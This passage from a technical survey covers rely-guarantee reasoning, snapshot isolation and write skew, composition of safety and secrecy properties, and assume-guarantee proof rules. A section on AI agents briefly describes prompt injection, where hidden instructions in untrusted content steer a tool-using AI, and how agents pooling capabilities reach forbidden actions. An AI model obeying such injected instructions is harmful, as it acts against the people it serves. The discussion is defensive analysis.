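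Some algorithms let processes access shared data without a lock, and later logics handle these algorithms by combining ownership with rely conditions. A rely condition can also express ownership directly. For example, *Practical Rely/Guarantee Verification of an Efficient Lock for seL4 on Multicore Architectures* (2024) uses a condition that requires x to stay unchanged while process i holds the lock and leaves x unconstrained at other times.

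Such proofs still take a lot of work. Brookes and O'Hearn report that one team used 216,000 lines of proof script to verify key modules of a commercial operating-system kernel. The team spent four person-years developing the framework and another verifying the first module. The remaining modules, about 900 lines of C, took six person-months, so the team did most of the work before it could reuse anything.

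### Choosing a rely condition

A rely condition that allows every change is useless for most purposes, because no informative assertion about shared memory is stable under it. At the other extreme, the condition b′ = b makes every assertion about the balance stable, but it rules out any concurrent process that changes the balance. Jones treats this condition as the default when a specification states no rely, because ordinary sequential proofs implicitly assume it.

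Some useful conditions between the extremes cannot be expressed directly. A rely has to be transitive, so if it allows B to add 1 to the counter once, it must allow B to do so any number of times. If A's designer wants to rely on B adding at most 1 in total, the rely needs an auxiliary variable that records whether B has already acted.

A rely that worked for an abstract design can also fail for the actual program. Jones's main example is a search for the lowest position in an array whose element has some property. Several processes share a variable t, the lowest such position found so far, and each relies on t never rising. A later version replaces t with two variables, e for even positions and o for odd ones, and takes t to be the smaller of them. The process that searches the even positions now relies on no other process changing e, which the original condition does not imply. If another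 process raises e from 6 to 8 while o stays at 3, t is still 3, but the result of the even search is lost. Jones had to prove again that the processes could coexist, even though the method was meant to avoid such late rechecks.

### Progress

A guarantee condition restricts the steps a process takes but cannot make it take any. A process that stops forever while holding a lock satisfies every guarantee, and the processes waiting for that lock never finish. Their triples remain valid because they do not cover termination.

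Two processes can also block each other. Suppose one transfer locks account 1 and then account 2, while another locks account 2 and then account 1. If each takes its first lock before the other takes its second, both wait forever, although every balance stays correct. Locking accounts in numerical order prevents this, but only if every process that uses the accounts follows the same order. Each team therefore has to know a convention that is not in any rely condition or resource invariant above.

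Jones's 1983 method did not handle deadlock. Owicki and Gries offered a test for it, which uses the assertions to show that the processes can never reach a state where at least one is waiting and all the others are waiting or finished. To prove termination, they also required that no process increase the quantity that another process's loop is supposed to decrease. But Apt and Olderog report that researchers later found a simple parallel program that runs forever even though the method, with this requirement, proves that it terminates. Letting each process assume that the others will eventually act can also make their promises about liveness circular, which requires separate proof rules.

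## How correct database transactions together break an invariant

Most programmers who share data through a database never write a rely condition. They group each program's reads and writes into a *transaction* and let the database control interference. A transaction ends by *committing*, which makes all its changes permanent and visible to others, or by *aborting*, which discards them.

The programmer must still prove that each transaction meets a requirement stated in *A Critique of ANSI SQL Isolation Levels* (Berenson, Bernstein and colleagues, 1995): if the database satisfies its invariant when the transaction starts, it must satisfy it when the transaction commits. If I is the invariant and T is the transaction running alone, this requirement is the Hoare triple `{I} T {I}`. Because the precondition and postcondition are the same, any number of these transactions can run one after another,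 in any order, and preserve the invariant.

### Serializability

An execution is *serializable* if it has the same effect as running the committed transactions one at a time in some order. Since the triples can be chained in any order, a serializable execution that starts in a valid state also ends in one. Ports and Grittner (2012) explain in *Serializable Snapshot Isolation in PostgreSQL* that this appeals to users because a transaction that does the right thing alone also does it in any mix of concurrent transactions. Nobody has to compare the transactions with one another or tell the database what the invariant is, because serializability preserves every condition that each transaction preserves alone.

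The traditional way to get serializability is *two-phase locking*. A transaction locks every item before reading or writing it, and takes no new locks once it has released one. Several transactions can hold read locks on the same item, but a write lock excludes all other transactions. The method is sound but slow when many transactions read, because a long report can hold up every update to the data it covers. Partly for this reason, all major database products defaulted to weaker settings when Fekete, Liarokapis and colleagues wrote *Making Snapshot Isolation Serializable* (2005).

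### Snapshot isolation and write skew

One popular weaker setting is *snapshot isolation*. Each transaction reads from a snapshot that contains only what was committed before the transaction started. Its own writes stay private until it commits. Under a rule called "first committer wins", the database aborts a transaction if another transaction has written any of the same items and committed since the first one started.

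This rule prevents the two 60-dollar withdrawals from overdrawing an account that holds 100 dollars. Both update the same balance, so only one can commit. When the other retries, it reads a balance of 40 dollars and rejects the withdrawal.

Now suppose a couple has two accounts, x and y, holding 70 and 80 dollars. The bank lets either account go negative as long as the sum stays at least 0. Transaction A withdraws 100 from x after checking that the sum is at least 100, and transaction B does the same with y. Either one alone leaves a sum of 50. If B runs after A, it finds only 50 and withdraws nothing. But under snapshot isolation, both can start before either commits:

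| | Reads | Check | Writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | x = 70, y = 80 | 150 ≥ 100 | x = −30 |
| B | x = 70, y = 80 | 150 ≥ 100 | y = −20 |

The accounts end with a sum of −50. The database compares only what the transactions wrote. A wrote x and B wrote y, so it finds no write conflict and lets both commit. But their reads and writes do conflict, because each transaction read a balance that the other changed. In rely-guarantee terms, B relies on x not falling, but A does not guarantee this.

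Berenson and colleagues named this anomaly *write skew* in a critique of the 1992 SQL standard, which distinguished its isolation levels by which of three problems they allow. A transaction may read data that another has not committed, get a different value when it rereads a row, or get a different set of rows when it repeats a search. Snapshot isolation prevents all three as the standard literally defines them, but it is still not serializable. The standard also requires its highest level to be fully serializable, but its table of the three problems led many people to think that preventing them was enough. Before version 9.1, PostgreSQL gave users snapshot isolation when they asked for serializable transactions, and Oracle's database still did so in 2012.

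### Repairing the application

Fekete and colleagues describe two ways to prevent write skew without changing the database. The programmer can make each transaction treat its read of the other account as a write, which `SELECT FOR UPDATE` does in Oracle. Or the bank can store the sum as a third item that every withdrawal must update. Either way, A and B write the same item, so one of them aborts.

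The first repair fails when there is no existing row to lock. Suppose no employee may be assigned more than eight hours of work in one day. Two transactions each find no assignments for an employee that day, and each adds a five-hour assignment, for a total of ten hours. Storing a total for each employee and day would solve the problem by giving both transactions a row to lock.

Some database designers consider such repairs good enough. *Aurora DSQL* (2026) describes a database that offers only snapshot isolation. It does not offer serializability because that would also require aborts when one transaction reads what another writes, and reads are far more common than writes. The database's designers report that customers have built correct applications with `FOR UPDATE` and table designs that force conflicting writes.

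But someone has to find every pair of transactions that needs a repair. Ports and Grittner describe the Wisconsin court system, whose database held warrant information in hundreds of tables. More than 20 full-time programmers were writing new queries and software tools were generating others, so it was not feasible to check all the interactions and recheck them after every change. The method has the same drawback as Owicki and Gries's interference test: a new transaction can make an old one unsafe even though nobody has edited the old one.

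### Two consecutive dependencies

Fekete and colleagues also found a pattern that every such failure must contain. There is a *read-write dependency* from transaction T to transaction U if T reads one version of an item and U writes the next. T did not read U's change, so T must come before U in any equivalent serial order. In the example, A read the old y, so A must come before B, and B read the old x, so B must come before A. These dependencies form a cycle, so no serial order satisfies both. An execution under snapshot isolation is serializable if its dependencies contain no such cycle.

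A dependency also puts T before U when U reads or overwrites what T wrote. Under snapshot isolation, U can do either only if T commits before U starts. If T and U overlap in time, any dependency between them must therefore be a read-write one.

The theorem is that every cycle contains two consecutive read-write dependencies, T₁ → T₂ → T₃, in which T₂ overlaps in time with both of the others. T₁ and T₃ may be the same transaction, as in write skew. The proof takes T₃ to be the transaction in the cycle that commits first:

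1. A dependency of any kind from T to U requires T to start before U commits. So T₂ started before T₃ committed.
2. T₂ did not commit before T₃ did, so T₂ and T₃ overlap.
3. T₁ started before T₂ committed. T₂ started before T₃ committed, and T₁ committed no earlier than T₃, so T₁ and T₂ overlap too.
4. Both dependencies connect overlapping transactions, so both are read-write dependencies.

The pattern can involve a transaction that writes nothing. In another of the paper's examples, a customer's checking and savings accounts both hold $0. A withdrawal of $10 from checking starts and takes its snapshot. A deposit of $20 into savings then runs and commits, and a read-only transaction prints a statement showing $0 in checking and $20 in savings. The withdrawal commits last. Because its snapshot shows both accounts empty, it adds a $1 overdraft charge, leaving checking at −$11. The statement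 includes the deposit but not the withdrawal, which implies that the deposit came first and there should have been no charge. Without the statement, the result would match a serial order with the withdrawal first. The dependencies run from the statement to the withdrawal and from the withdrawal to the deposit.

### Catching the pattern at run time

Cahill, Röhm and Fekete (2008), in *Serializable Isolation for Snapshot Databases*, used this theorem to make the database itself prevent the failures. Their method, *serializable snapshot isolation*, keeps two flags for each transaction, which record whether it has an incoming and an outgoing read-write dependency with overlapping transactions. If a transaction has both flags set, the database aborts one of the transactions involved. In the bank example, A and B each acquire both flags, so the database aborts one of them. When retried, that transaction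 reads a sum of 50 and withdraws nothing.

To detect the dependencies, the database leaves a marker on each item a transaction reads. The marker does not make writers wait. It must stay in place after the reader commits until every transaction that overlapped with the reader has finished, because one of them may still overwrite the item.

The method catches every cycle but also aborts some harmless transactions, since two consecutive dependencies are not always part of a cycle. A later variant avoids these unnecessary aborts by checking for complete cycles. Ports and Grittner rejected it for PostgreSQL because tracking the additional dependencies takes more memory.

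In Cahill and colleagues' prototype, the method reduced throughput by 10–15% when there was little contention, mainly through unnecessary aborts. The prototype recorded conflicts by page of storage rather than by row, so transactions that touched different rows could appear to conflict. PostgreSQL tracks individual rows where it can, and its costs were lower. Ports and Grittner measured them on a simulated auction site in which 85% of the transactions only read data:

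| Method | Requests per second | Transactions aborted |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot isolation | 435 | 0.004% |
| Serializable snapshot isolation | 422 | 0.03% |
| Two-phase locking | 208 | 0.76% |

Serializability reduced throughput by 3% here, and about three transactions in 10,000 had to retry. On a benchmark modeled on order processing, the slowdown was 5% with all data in memory, and fewer than 0.25% of transactions failed in a larger test limited by disk speed. So for workloads like these, performance is a weak reason to accept write skew. However, these figures come from a single database server, and coordination takes longer when servers are far apart.

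### Which invariants need no coordination

Locks make one transaction wait for another, and snapshots may make one abort because of another, but some invariants can be preserved without either. Bailis and colleagues (2014), in *Coordination Avoidance in Database Systems*, consider copies of a database that process transactions independently and merge their results later. Suppose two copies start from the same valid state and reach new states by running transactions from a given set and merging results, with every state along the way valid. The set is *invariant confluent* if merging any two states reached this way always produces a valid state. The copies can then run the transactions without communicating; otherwise, some coordination is necessary.

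Whether the merged database is valid depends on both the invariant and the operation. Suppose a payroll database requires every user ID to be unique, and the transactions only remove users. Each copy starts with unique IDs, and removing users cannot create a duplicate, so the merged database is valid.

Now suppose the database contains two users, Ann and Bob, and the invariant is that at least one user remains. One copy removes Ann while the other removes Bob. Each copy is valid because it has one user left, but merging the removals leaves none. The couple's accounts fail in the same way if merging adds up the changes. Each copy can subtract 100 from 150, but together they subtract 200. Deposits are safe because adding money to either account cannot make the sum negative.

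This test requires a complete list of invariants. If the payroll team forgets to write down that somebody must remain, the removals will pass the test. Serializability would have protected the forgotten rule as long as each transaction preserved it on its own.

### Failures in deployed systems

Serializability protects only what the programmer has put inside a transaction. In *ACIDRain*, Warszawski and Bailis (2017) looked for mistakes of this kind in 12 popular online-shopping applications, which ran on about two million websites. They used each application normally and recorded the database commands that each request issued. Their tool built a finite graph representing every way those requests could repeat and overlap, and searched it for results that no serial order could produce. They tried to turn the suspicious cases into attacks on three invariants: stock records must be correct, a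 gift card can't pay out more than its value, and customers must pay for what they receive.

Researchers confirmed 22 attacks on online shopping applications. In three of the applications, a customer could spend one gift card any number of times by sending several checkout requests at once. All 22 attacks worked at the default isolation settings of popular databases, and 17 worked even at the strongest setting those databases offered, because the programmers had used transactions incorrectly.

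A program that checks a balance in one transaction and subtracts from it in another makes the same mistake as one that releases a lock between the two steps. The subtraction alone does not satisfy `{I} T {I}`, so stronger isolation can't fix the program.

Ordinary customers would rarely trigger such errors, but attackers can trigger them on purpose by sending requests at the same time. In March 2014, an attacker sent thousands of simultaneous transfer requests to Flexcoin, a Bitcoin exchange, and moved coins out of accounts before their balances updated. The attacker repeated this across several accounts and emptied the exchange, which shut down.

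The database can also fail to provide the isolation it advertises. *MariaDB Galera Cluster 12.1.2* (2026), a report by Jepsen, which tests distributed databases, found that the product loses updates even when no machine or network fails. In one case from a MariaDB bug report, a transaction read a list as 2, 3, 5 and appended 6, but later reads showed 2, 3, 5, 10, 6. Another transaction had appended 10 in between, and under snapshot isolation one of the two should have aborted.

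In 2020, Jepsen found that even PostgreSQL's serializable setting had a bug in which concurrent inserts and updates could produce transactions that each missed the other's effects. The bug had apparently been there since version 9.1, which introduced serializable snapshot isolation. The theorem about consecutive dependencies was correct, but it doesn't guarantee that a given program detects those dependencies.

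A different problem arises in Datomic, a database whose transactions can contain several functions. Jepsen's *Datomic Pro 1.0.7075* (2024) found that separate transactions were serializable, with stronger guarantees between them than advertised. Within a transaction, however, the functions behave as if they ran concurrently. Datomic's *Composing Transactions by Example* discusses a grant that officials may approve or deny only if nobody has already done either. If one transaction contains both an approve function and a deny function, each can read the grant as undecided, and the database combines their outputs. The grant could then be both approved and denied, although each function correctly checked the rule. Datomic recommends checking the resulting record instead.

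### Transactions for AI agents

AI agents that share files, databases and web services can overwrite one another's work in the same way. *S-Bus* (2026) describes two agents that read the same shared text and each prepare a valid change, but one change silently overwrites the other. The system sits between the agents and the shared text, uses each agent's web requests to reconstruct what it has read, and checks at commit time whether that material has changed.

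Such a check depends on a complete record of reads. On a set of software-repair tasks, S-Bus could not observe 74% of the agents' reads, according to *CoAgent* (2026). Write skew involves no conflicting writes, so a system that misses the reads will miss the conflict. In *Tracking State Footprints*, Mraz, Şerban and colleagues (2026) therefore propose recording everything an agent reads and writes, including its own context and the state of outside services. They found that current software for coordinating agents does not track this, and that concurrency errors appear even in simple coding tasks.

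Aborting is also harder for agents. The longer transactions in Cahill and colleagues' tests took 10 to 20 milliseconds, so a retry took little time, but an agent may lose an hour of work. Mraz and colleagues add that agents cannot replay a failed run deterministically. The second attempt may take different actions, so a certificate for the first would not cover the second.

*CoAgent* instead notifies the agent of a conflict and lets it repair its work, undoing earlier actions where necessary. In the bank example, agent B would learn that x had fallen to −30 and could cancel its withdrawal. The language model judges at run time whether a conflict matters, which could avoid many unnecessary reruns. But if an agent wrongly dismisses a real conflict, the invariant breaks, whereas a false alarm under serializable snapshot isolation only makes a transaction run again. Any proof that such a system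 preserves an invariant therefore has to assume that the model's judgment is right or rely on a separate check of the result.

*Agentic Transaction* (2026) proposes training a language model to choose how strictly to isolate agents working on related tasks. This could improve performance if every available choice were safe. If some choices permit write skew, a wrong prediction has the same effect as running a database at too weak an isolation level.

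Agents can also repeat the mistake behind most of the shopping-site attacks. Suppose an agent reads a balance in one tool call and pays an invoice in another, and each call runs as its own transaction. Another agent can spend the money in between, even if both calls are serializable. To prevent this, the payment call has to recheck the balance, or both calls have to run as one transaction.

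## Properties that every part has and the whole lacks

Under snapshot isolation, each of the couple's withdrawals preserves the bank's invariant when it runs alone, but the two together break it. Many other properties can also hold for every component and fail for the whole system. A property is *closed under composition* if a system must have it whenever all of its components do.

Charpentier and Chandy (2000), in *Reasoning about Composition Using Property Transformers and Their Conjugates*, call a property *universal* if a system has it whenever all of its components do. They illustrate this with bags of colored balls, where composing two bags means pouring them together. "No ball is blue" is universal, but "all the balls are blue, or all the balls are red" is not, because a bag of blue balls and a bag of red balls each have the property and the combined bag lacks it.

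Program invariants are universal, meaning that an invariant shared by every component is also an invariant of the whole. Ehmety and Paulson confirmed this in *Program Composition in Isabelle/UNITY* using a proof assistant, a program that checks proofs. In their setting, each step of the composed program is a step of one of its components, so a condition that holds at the start and is preserved by every component's steps always holds in the whole.

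This argument needs a strict definition of an invariant: each step must preserve the condition from *every* state in which it is true, including states that the component would never reach alone. By that definition, b ≥ 0 is not an invariant of the program that checks the balance and then subtracts 60 dollars. If the balance drops to 40 after the check, b ≥ 0 still holds, but the subtraction makes it false. Proving only that the balance stays non-negative whenever the program runs alone establishes a weaker property, which is not universal. Charpentier (2005) compares several definitions of an invariant and finds that whether invariants compose depends on the definition.

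### Deadlock

Components that are each free from deadlock can deadlock when combined. For example, two transfers that lock the same accounts in opposite orders can each finish when run alone, but they can block each other forever when run concurrently.

One repair is to require every process to take its locks in one shared order. This stronger property is universal, because whether one process follows the order does not depend on what the others do. It also rules out deadlock. In a circle of waiting processes, the one holding the lock that comes last in the shared order would have to be waiting for an earlier lock, which the rule forbids.

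The other repair is to check the whole system. *Runtime locking correctness validator*, by Molnar and van de Ven, describes a tool in the Linux kernel that does this. Whenever a task requests lock Y while holding lock X, the tool adds an arrow from X to Y in a kernel-wide graph, and it reports an error if the arrows form a cycle. If another task takes the same locks in the opposite order an hour later, the tool reports the cycle even though neither task ever had to wait. Testers therefore need to trigger each simple sequence of locks only once, without reproducing the rare timing that makes several sequences deadlock. The tool can't find a deadlock that involves a sequence nobody has triggered.

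If a property is not closed under composition, engineers have to replace it with a stronger property that is, or check the original property on the whole system. The Linux tool checks the whole system without searching its every state. Its graph records little about the kernel except the order in which locks are acquired, and a typical desktop has fewer than 1,000 kinds of lock.

### Secure systems that leak when connected

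Secrecy can fail to compose in a less obvious way. Daryl McCullough studied the problem in *Specifications for Multi-Level Security and a Hook-Up Property* (1987) and *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (1988). He considered computer systems that handle both secret ("high") and unclassified ("low") messages. One definition of security, *deducibility security*, requires that whatever a low-level user sees is consistent with every possible sequence of high-level inputs, including no inputs at all.

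Brackin, Foley and colleagues (1996), in *Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment*, a report that McCullough co-wrote, describe two systems that are each secure in this sense but leak when connected:

- System A receives and sends any number of high-level messages. At some point it sends the low-level message "stop", followed by "odd" or "even", depending on how many high-level messages it received and sent before "stop".
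- System B does the same, except that it receives "stop" from outside instead of sending it.

Suppose a low-level user sees A report "odd". The total might be odd because A received one message and sent none, or because it received none and sent one. Since A can send high-level messages at any time, either report is consistent with any sequence of inputs. The same is true of B.

When A and B are connected, each receives the other's high-level messages, and A's "stop" goes to B. Outsiders can still send high-level messages to either system. Every message between A and B adds one to both counts. If they exchange three messages and no outsider sends anything, both report "odd". If an outsider also sends one message to A, A counts four and reports "even", while B still reports "odd". A low-level user who sees the reports disagree knows that an outsider sent a high-level input. This leak is small,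 but Brackin and colleagues note that combining several slightly leaky systems can produce a very leaky one.

Each system alone could hide an input by sending an extra message. Once the two are connected, an extra message changes both counts and can't hide a difference between them. An engineer could also find a weakness in B by examining it alone. If a high-level input arrives immediately before "stop", B has no chance to send an extra message, so its report differs from the one it would have given without the input.

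McCullough's stronger property, *restrictiveness*, rules this out. Call two states equivalent if they contain the same low-level information, and call two sequences of messages equivalent if they match once the high-level messages are deleted. A system is restrictive if it meets three conditions:

1. It accepts every input in every state.
2. If two equivalent states receive equivalent inputs, then for any state that one of them can reach, the other can reach an equivalent state.
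3. If one of two equivalent states can produce a sequence of outputs, the other can produce an equivalent sequence and again reach an equivalent state.

A high-level input is equivalent to no input, so condition 2 requires it to leave the system in an equivalent state. B fails because the input changes whether its count is odd, and a "stop" right afterward makes that difference visible.

Restrictiveness is closed under composition because condition 3 for one system guarantees the equivalent inputs that condition 2 requires for the other. If two runs of the connected pair start from equivalent states and the first system sends something in one run, then by condition 3 it can send an equivalent sequence in the other. The second system then receives equivalent inputs in both runs, so by condition 2 it can reach equivalent states.

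Abadi and Lamport's composition principle does not apply directly to secrecy. McLean (1994), in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*, explains that the principle covers properties of single traces. A single trace can show that a balance went negative, but whether a system keeps a secret depends on what else the system could have done. A system that allows every combination of high-level and low-level behavior reveals nothing about the high-level behavior. If every trace is removed except those in which the low-level output repeats the high-level input, the remaining system reveals that input in full. A programmer who implements a secure specification can therefore create a leak just by settling choices the specification left open.

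McLean's *separability* is a simpler property that also composes. Under it, any possible high-level behavior can occur alongside any possible low-level behavior. This is demanding, since it also forbids harmless flows from low to high. Engineers can instead limit how they connect the systems. *Noninterference* is a related property, under which high-level inputs do not affect what low-level users see. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995), in *The composability of non-interference*, proved McCullough's conjecture that it composes if there is no feedback. In the example, if B's high-level messages went to an outsider instead of back to A, B could change its own count without changing A's, and a disagreement would reveal nothing.

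Secrecy fails to compose in current hardware models. Processors save time by guessing what a program will do next, and they make several kinds of guess. *Detecting speculative leaks with compositional semantics* (2026) reports that a program can be secure under each kind alone but insecure when a processor combines them.

### Agents that pool their abilities

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) applies the question to AI agents. In its model, an agent starts with a set of capabilities, and rules define which capabilities together produce a new one. Applying the rules until nothing new appears gives the set's *closure*. A set is safe if its closure contains no forbidden capability.

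Two safe sets of capabilities can have an unsafe union, and the proof needs only three capabilities. Suppose one agent can read a company's payroll records, another can send email outside the company, and the forbidden capability, emailing salaries to outsiders, requires both. The agents can reach it only together. This failure requires a rule with more than one prerequisite. If every rule had only one, the forbidden capability would trace back to a single starting capability, and the agent that held it would have been unsafe from the start.

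AI developers already worry about a similar combination. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) cites work by OpenAI and Anthropic on prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in untrusted content that an AI system reads. The attack does more damage when the system can also use privileged tools.

Spera concedes that the mathematical observation is not new. Logicians already knew that combining two sets of facts can yield conclusions that neither yields alone, and security researchers have for decades studied attackers who combine privileges. Spera has a commercial interest in the subject, because a provisional patent covers the paper's methods.

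To see how common joint prerequisites are, Spera examined 900 records of multi-tool tasks from two public benchmarks. In 42.6% of them (47.4% for ToolBench and 36.5% for TaskBench), at least one step needed several capabilities at once. These numbers don't measure how often safe agents become unsafe together, because a joint prerequisite doesn't have to involve anything forbidden. For example, an assistant might need both a price and a visa check before it books a flight. An automatic rule identified the ToolBench dependencies, and Spera acknowledges that it may have counted too many or too few. Replication on two more benchmarks was still pending.

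Spera draws a much stronger conclusion from the theorem: a system whose designers check its components separately has no formal guarantee of safety, and the failure "cannot be patched by better component design". This is true if the check asks only what each agent can do alone. It is false of component checks in general, because sound contract rules exist. In the payroll example, two contracts are enough:

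- The payroll agent guarantees that it never passes on an individual salary.
- The email agent guarantees that it never sends out an individual salary, assuming that it never receives one.

An engineer can verify each agent separately, and if the payroll agent is the email agent's only source of salaries, the payroll agent's guarantee establishes the email agent's assumption. *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020) gives a general version of this argument for safety properties, which again depends on no component being the first to cause a violation. Spera's test of each agent in isolation also assumes that nothing else will supply the missing capability, but no other agent guarantees this.

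If agents automatically share everything they can do, as in Spera's model, these contracts are not available. Component checks can still work with a stronger property. "Cannot read payroll records" is universal, and if every agent has it, no group can email salaries. "Cannot send outside email" works equally well. But each property excludes an agent that the other allows, and a property that allowed both agents would not be universal. The property in the example therefore has no least restrictive replacement, so somebody has to choose which ability to give up. Charpentier and Chandy note that some other properties also lack a least restrictive replacement.

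Checking the whole avoids that choice and, in this model, takes little computation. The checker pools the agents' capabilities and computes one closure, in time proportional to the total size of the rules. Spera also proposes listing all the minimal unsafe sets in advance, which could take far longer because there may be exponentially many. To decide whether one given set is minimal, it is enough to compute its closure, then recompute the closure with each capability removed in turn. The paper's claim that this problem is coNP-complete, which would mean that no fast method exists unless P = NP, therefore appears to be mistaken. In *Capability Safety as Datalog* (2026), Spera translates the rules into a database query language whose standard algorithms can update the result after a change without starting over.

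### Two certificates for one action

Separate checks can also fail to combine when each covers a different kind of error in the same action. Delattre, Wang and Cao (2026), in *CAGE*, consider an agent that acts on a record returned by a tool. The record contains a number, such as a risk score, and a label identifying its source. The number may be slightly out of date, the label may be wrong, and the highest acceptable score depends on the label.

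Suppose the agent may approve a payment if the score x is at most 10. If the label is wrong, the correct limit could be 8. The true score could also be up to 3 higher than the recorded one.

| Check | Condition | Scores that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Only the score may be wrong | x + 3 ≤ 10 | up to 7 |
| Only the label may be wrong | x ≤ 8 | up to 8 |
| Both may be wrong | x + 3 ≤ 8 | up to 5 |

For any score above 5 and up to 7, both separate checks pass but the joint check fails. If the recorded score is 6, the true score could be 9 when the correct limit is 8. Each certificate is correct under the assumption that the other error is absent. *CAGE* gives a theorem that such cases exist, and for a limit like this one the range of failing scores is as wide as the smaller of the two errors, here 2.

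The gatekeeper can fix this by checking the possible errors jointly. For every label that might be correct, it tests the score with the full numerical error added. In Delattre and colleagues' tests, allowing one mistake in the labels left only 8 to 18 possibilities to try. However, the gatekeeper then sends a payment with a score of 6 to a human reviewer even when the record is accurate. The certificate depends on the stated error limits being correct. If the true score can be 4 higher than the recorded one, a payment with a score of 5 passes the joint check but may be unsafe.

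## Assume-guarantee rules and when circular reasoning is sound

The contracts for the payroll and email agents fit together easily because only the email agent needs an assumption about the other. Write `⟨A⟩ M ⟨G⟩` to mean that every trace of component M that satisfies the assumption A also satisfies the guarantee G. The rule for one-way dependence is:

from `⟨true⟩ M₁ ⟨A⟩` and `⟨A⟩ M₂ ⟨G⟩`, infer `⟨true⟩ M₁ ∥ M₂ ⟨G⟩`.

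Every trace satisfies "true", so M₁ must guarantee A without assuming anything about its environment. The rule is sound because a trace of the composition is also a trace of each component. Such a trace satisfies A because M₁ guarantees A, and it also satisfies G because M₂ guarantees G whenever A holds.

The rule is also complete, meaning that it can prove every true conclusion of this form. As in Cook's proof about intermediate assertions, an exact description always works, so A can be a full description of M₁. But using such an A amounts to checking the whole system at once.

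*On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning Methods* (Namjoshi and Trefler, 2010) compares this rule to Hoare's rule for sequential composition, with A as the intermediate assertion. The proof treats the two components as a pipeline even if they send messages back and forth, which can be an awkward fit. *Formal Verification of McMillan's Compositional Assume-Guarantee Rule* (Rushby, 2001) gives an example from the Time-Triggered Architecture, a design for fault-tolerant real-time systems. The architecture's clock synchronization depends on knowing which computers belong to the group, and its method for tracking membership depends on synchronized clocks, so the proof of each needs the other's conclusion.

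### Why the simple circular rule fails

Rushby credits the idea of letting each component assume the other's guarantee to Misra and Chandy, who published it in 1981 for networks of processes, and to Jones, whose rely and guarantee conditions apply it to shared memory. This early work concerned safety properties. In 1985, Pnueli proposed rules in temporal logic, a language for statements about what is always or eventually true, that covered liveness as well. The simplest circular rule would be:

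from `⟨G₂⟩ M₁ ⟨G₁⟩` and `⟨G₁⟩ M₂ ⟨G₂⟩`, infer `⟨true⟩ M₁ ∥ M₂ ⟨G₁ and G₂⟩`.

This rule is unsound. In Rushby's counterexample, two flags x and y start at 0. M₁ waits until y is 1 and then sets x to 1, while M₂ waits until x is 1 and then sets y to 1. Let G₁ be "x is eventually 1" and G₂ be "y is eventually 1". Both premises are true, but each process waits forever for the other. The premises establish only that G₁ and G₂ are either both true or both false, and here they are both false.

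The rule can fail for safety properties too. Let G₁ and G₂ both be "the balance is never negative". Any component satisfies this guarantee in every trace that satisfies the identical assumption, so the rule would "prove" that no pair of programs can overdraw the account. A sound rule must depend on when each property holds.

### Holding one step longer

Now let one process repeatedly copy y into x while the other repeatedly copies x into y. Both flags again start at 0, and the goal is to prove that they stay there. The contracts are:

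- For every n, if y is 0 in the first n states, then x is 0 in the first n + 1 states.
- For every n, if x is 0 in the first n states, then y is 0 in the first n + 1 states.

The proof is by induction on n:

1. For n = 0 there are no states to check, so both flags are trivially 0 in all of them.
2. If both flags are 0 in the first n states, the contracts imply that both are 0 in the first n + 1 states.

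Both flags are therefore 0 forever. The proof uses only the contracts, so it works for any two processes that satisfy them.

Without the extra state, each contract would require only that one flag stays 0 for as long as the other does, and a trace in which both flags change to 1 in the same step would satisfy both contracts. Abadi and Lamport show that the weaker contract is enough if no single step can violate both the assumption and the guarantee. This condition usually holds when only one component acts at a time.

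Their 1995 paper uses this idea to define contracts in general. A trace satisfies a contract with assumption E and guarantee M if it meets two conditions:

- For every n, if the first n states are consistent with E, then the first n + 1 states are consistent with M.
- If the whole trace satisfies E, then it also satisfies M.

"Consistent" means that some continuation would satisfy the property. Every finite beginning is consistent with "x is eventually 1", so only the second condition constrains liveness.

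In their 1993 paper, Abadi and Lamport defined a trace as satisfying a contract if the guarantee held or the assumption failed. They later replaced this definition because it allowed a component to break its guarantee before the environment broke the assumption. For example, a keyboard system that assumes the user presses one key at a time could crash on Monday and still satisfy its contract because the user pressed two keys at once on Tuesday.

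Their Composition Theorem states when a set of these contracts implies a contract for the whole system. The *safety part* of a property is the strongest safety property that follows from it. Suppose each component i guarantees Mᵢ under assumption Eᵢ, and the whole system should guarantee M under assumption E. The theorem requires that:

1. The safety parts of E and of all the component guarantees together imply each Eᵢ.
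2. E and all the component guarantees together imply M.
3. The safety parts of the component guarantees imply the safety part of M as long as E holds, and also when E fails and the system's variables then stop changing.

The third condition ensures that M holds one step longer than E. For the two flags, E is "true" and each process's assumption is the other's guarantee, so all three conditions follow immediately.

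Abadi and Lamport also apply the theorem to two queues in series that each hold up to N items. Each queue's specification assumes that its neighbors follow a protocol in which a sender waits for an acknowledgment before sending the next item. Together the queues behave as a single queue with a capacity of 2N + 1, because the channel between them can hold one more item.

The theorem's conditions are ordinary implications, which engineers can check with the same methods they use for a complete system. But the first condition uses only the safety parts of the guarantees, so the theorem normally cannot justify one component's assumption that another will eventually act.

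### Circular proofs of liveness

Some real systems need that kind of assumption. In a processor with several execution units, an instruction in unit A may wait for a result from unit B, and at another time B may wait for A. *Circular Compositional Reasoning about Liveness* (McMillan, 1999) shows how to handle such cases by considering when each obligation begins.

A proof can split "every request eventually gets an answer" into one statement for each time t, namely that any request arriving at time t eventually gets an answer. If some request is never answered, there is an earliest such request, so the proof can again rule out a first violation.

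Write `q ▷ p` to mean that p is true at each time t if q was true at every earlier time. For two components, McMillan's rule is:

from `⟨H⟩ M₁ ⟨p₂ ▷ p₁⟩` and `⟨H⟩ M₂ ⟨p₁ ▷ p₂⟩`, infer `⟨H⟩ M₁ ∥ M₂ ⟨always (p₁ and p₂)⟩`.

H is an assumption about the outside world. Rushby used the PVS proof assistant to check that this rule is sound, by induction over time. The final proof was a few lines long, although other groups had apparently spent months on a similar project without success.

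The rule correctly rejects the two processes that wait for each other's flags. Let p₁ be "x is eventually 1". At time 0 there is no earlier time at which to assume anything about y, so M₁ would have to set x to 1 without relying on y. M₁ can't do this, so the premise fails.

Many proofs also need an assumption about the same moment. McMillan allows a proof of p at time t to assume q at time t, provided q comes before p in a *well-founded* order (one with no infinite descending chain). For a finite set of properties, this means that every cycle of assumptions must include at least one that is limited to earlier times.

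McMillan's example is Tomasulo's algorithm, which lets a processor execute instructions out of order. An instruction waits until its operands arrive, and these are often the results of other instructions. The proof uses two properties:

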